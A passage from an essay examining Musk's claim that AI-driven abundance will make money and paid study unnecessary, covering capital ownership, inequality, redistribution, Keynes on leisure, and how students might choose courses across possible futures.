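A government could allocate seaside plots without money by giving everyone the same number of points to bid with and forbidding people to sell the points. Song shows that this can make access more equal, but it also blocks useful trades. A person who hates the sea could not swap her points for a nurse's time. If she could, the points would start to work like money.

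### Who would own the machines

About 60 per cent of income in a country like the United States goes to workers, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and shares. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines can do all work, nearly all income will go to owners of capital.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Even if everyone faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the income figure could settle at a level like 0.95. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

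One of Trammell and Patel's own examples supports Musk, however. A few families who own all the oases in a desert can charge a great deal for water. If they dig so many new ones that the desert becomes a swamp, water costs almost nothing and everyone else benefits. If people run out of things for robots to do, the owners of robots won't be able to charge much either, and Musk's reply about hoarding is a good one. But Trammell and Patel expect robots to stay useful as they multiply, in which case their owners will keep getting richer.

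So Musk's answers about money and about monopoly both depend on human wants having a limit. If wants have no limit, somebody has to redistribute the income. Musk's cheques would do that, but paying every American adult $60,000 a year would cost about $16 trillion, roughly three times what the federal government now collects. The economist Sanjeev Sanyal says universal high income would bankrupt a government that tried it, according to Business Today (2026). That is true at today's output, but if robots made the economy five times as large, the same cheques would take about a tenth of it.

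The government would still have to collect the money. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that rich countries rely mainly on taxing labour income, which could shrink just when people need help most. Taxing capital is harder because owners can build the next robot factory in another country, so Trammell and Patel want governments to coordinate. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) recommends taxing capital to pay for a basic income, or giving everyone a share of the capital from the start.

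Redistribution might become easier in one respect. Trammell and Patel point out that governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard. If machines do the work, that reason disappears. But voters or rulers still have to choose to share. When Musk predicted that money won't matter in 2036, the investor Vinod Khosla added that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

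Matt Novak (2026) of the technology site Gizmodo accuses Musk of working against such politics now. In *No One Gets Free Bread Until I Have Replaced Every Worker With a Robot*, published a month before the CCTV interview, he cites a post in which Musk endorsed the view that free grain had damaged ancient Rome. He also notes that about 4 million Americans have lost food assistance in the past year under a budget law passed by the Republicans, whom Musk supports. Novak asks why only people in the future should get a generous safety net.

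Musk could reply that Roman taxpayers had to pay for the grain, whereas robots would require no effort from anyone. His April post also shows that he accepts government payments in principle. But Novak's other point is harder to answer. Factories are far more productive than they were 200 years ago, but that alone did not feed the poor or insure the sick. Governments had to set up programmes to do it. For Musk's forecast to come true, a government would have to do the same on a much larger scale, and he has said little about how that would happen.

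### Studying without a wage

If money stopped mattering, nobody would study to earn more. Musk's remaining reason to study is that people must know what to ask the robots for. This reason is weak in the world he describes, because people could easily correct a bad request. A client with a limited budget needs to ask for the right house the first time, but if robots are as plentiful as Musk expects, she could ask for another when the first doesn't suit her.

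She cannot get back the years she spends on hobbies she doesn't enjoy, or in houses or company she doesn't like. In an age of abundance, time would be one of the few things a person could still waste, and knowing how to spend it well would matter more than writing a good prompt.

During a depression, John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that within a hundred years people in the leading economies would be four to eight times as rich and might work 15 hours a week. He said their "permanent problem" would then be how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2012).

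Keynes was roughly right about the growth in wealth. Income per person in Britain and the United States has more than quadrupled since he wrote, but most people with full-time jobs still work more than twice the 15 hours a week he predicted. They took much of the gain as bigger houses, longer lives and foreign holidays. Keynes partly allowed for this. He thought people could satisfy the needs they feel regardless of what others have, but that the desire to be above others might have no limit. Musk's prediction could fail for the same reason, because he also assumes that people will decide they have enough.

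Keynes worried about what people would do with free time. He quoted an epitaph for an overworked cleaner who looked forward to doing nothing for ever, with the heavens ringing with music but no part for her in the singing. Keynes wrote that such a life would be tolerable only for those who took part in the singing, "and how few of us can sing!"

His remark is a good argument for including the arts in Musk's list, but a poor one for studying as many subjects as possible. Singing well in a choir takes years of practice, and much of the pleasure comes from getting better. The same is true of proving theorems, restoring engines or reading Chinese poetry in the original. Wide study helps people find the pursuit they love, which was Musk's advice in 2021, but after that they need to study it in depth.

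People who love singing would still want to sing even if a robot could do it better, just as runners still run although cars are faster. Musk did not address the part of the interviewer's question about how young people can realise their own worth. The best answer may be that people who can do something they care about have less need of a salary to prove their worth.

### Choosing a course without knowing the outcome

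A student has to choose before she knows which future she will get.

| Outcome | What would help most | Course that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the abundance | Interests that can fill decades of free time | Wide study at first, then years on one or two chosen subjects |
| A few owners keep most of it | Savings, and skills that people want from a human being | A short route to good pay, or nursing, teaching or performing, with some economics and law |
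| A slow transition | A wage now and a way to change jobs | One field in depth and a second that AI affects differently |
| People lose control of AI | Making this less likely beforehand | Computer science, mathematics, law or international relations, in depth |

In the second outcome, it matters a great deal how soon a student starts earning. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a share of a fully automated economy to start accumulating capital as early as possible, since wages may not last. On that view, six years of broad, leisurely study would be a costly mistake. Studying economics and law wouldn't give her capital, but it would help her argue for a tax on the people who own it.

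The slow transition could be unpleasant even if it never looks like a disaster. Patel worries that AI might displace many workers without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thinks this is possible but unlikely, because technology able to replace so many people should also make the economy grow fast. Imas gives the example of American telephone companies, which replaced their operators with machines between about 1920 and 1940. Many of the women found other work at lower pay. An operator who had also trained as a bookkeeper would have had a better alternative.

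Study could help only before people lost control of AI altogether, because no course would protect a student afterwards. Musk told CCTV that AI safety rules need cooperation, and suggested a working group between China and the United States. The group would need people who understand how AI models can fail, and others who can negotiate a treaty and check that both sides keep it. These are jobs for specialists, so the 10 per cent risk Musk gave is a reason for some students to ignore his advice, a few minutes later, to study arts, sciences and engineering.

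For everyone else, it can make sense to prepare for a world where money still matters, even if they think it probably won't. Suppose a student accepts Musk's 90 per cent. If she trains as an engineer and abundance arrives when she is 35, she has lost a few years of more enjoyable study, but she has half a century to make up for it with an excellent robot tutor. If she samples 30 subjects and abundance never comes, she may struggle to pay the rent, which is much worse.

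Keynes gives her a reason not to put off everything else. He dreaded the change for ordinary people, who would have to drop within a few decades work habits bred into them over countless generations, and he found the idle rich of his day a depressing example. Someone who studies only for pay until she is 35 may not know what to do with herself when pay stops mattering. To avoid that, she could join the choir while she trains as an engineer.
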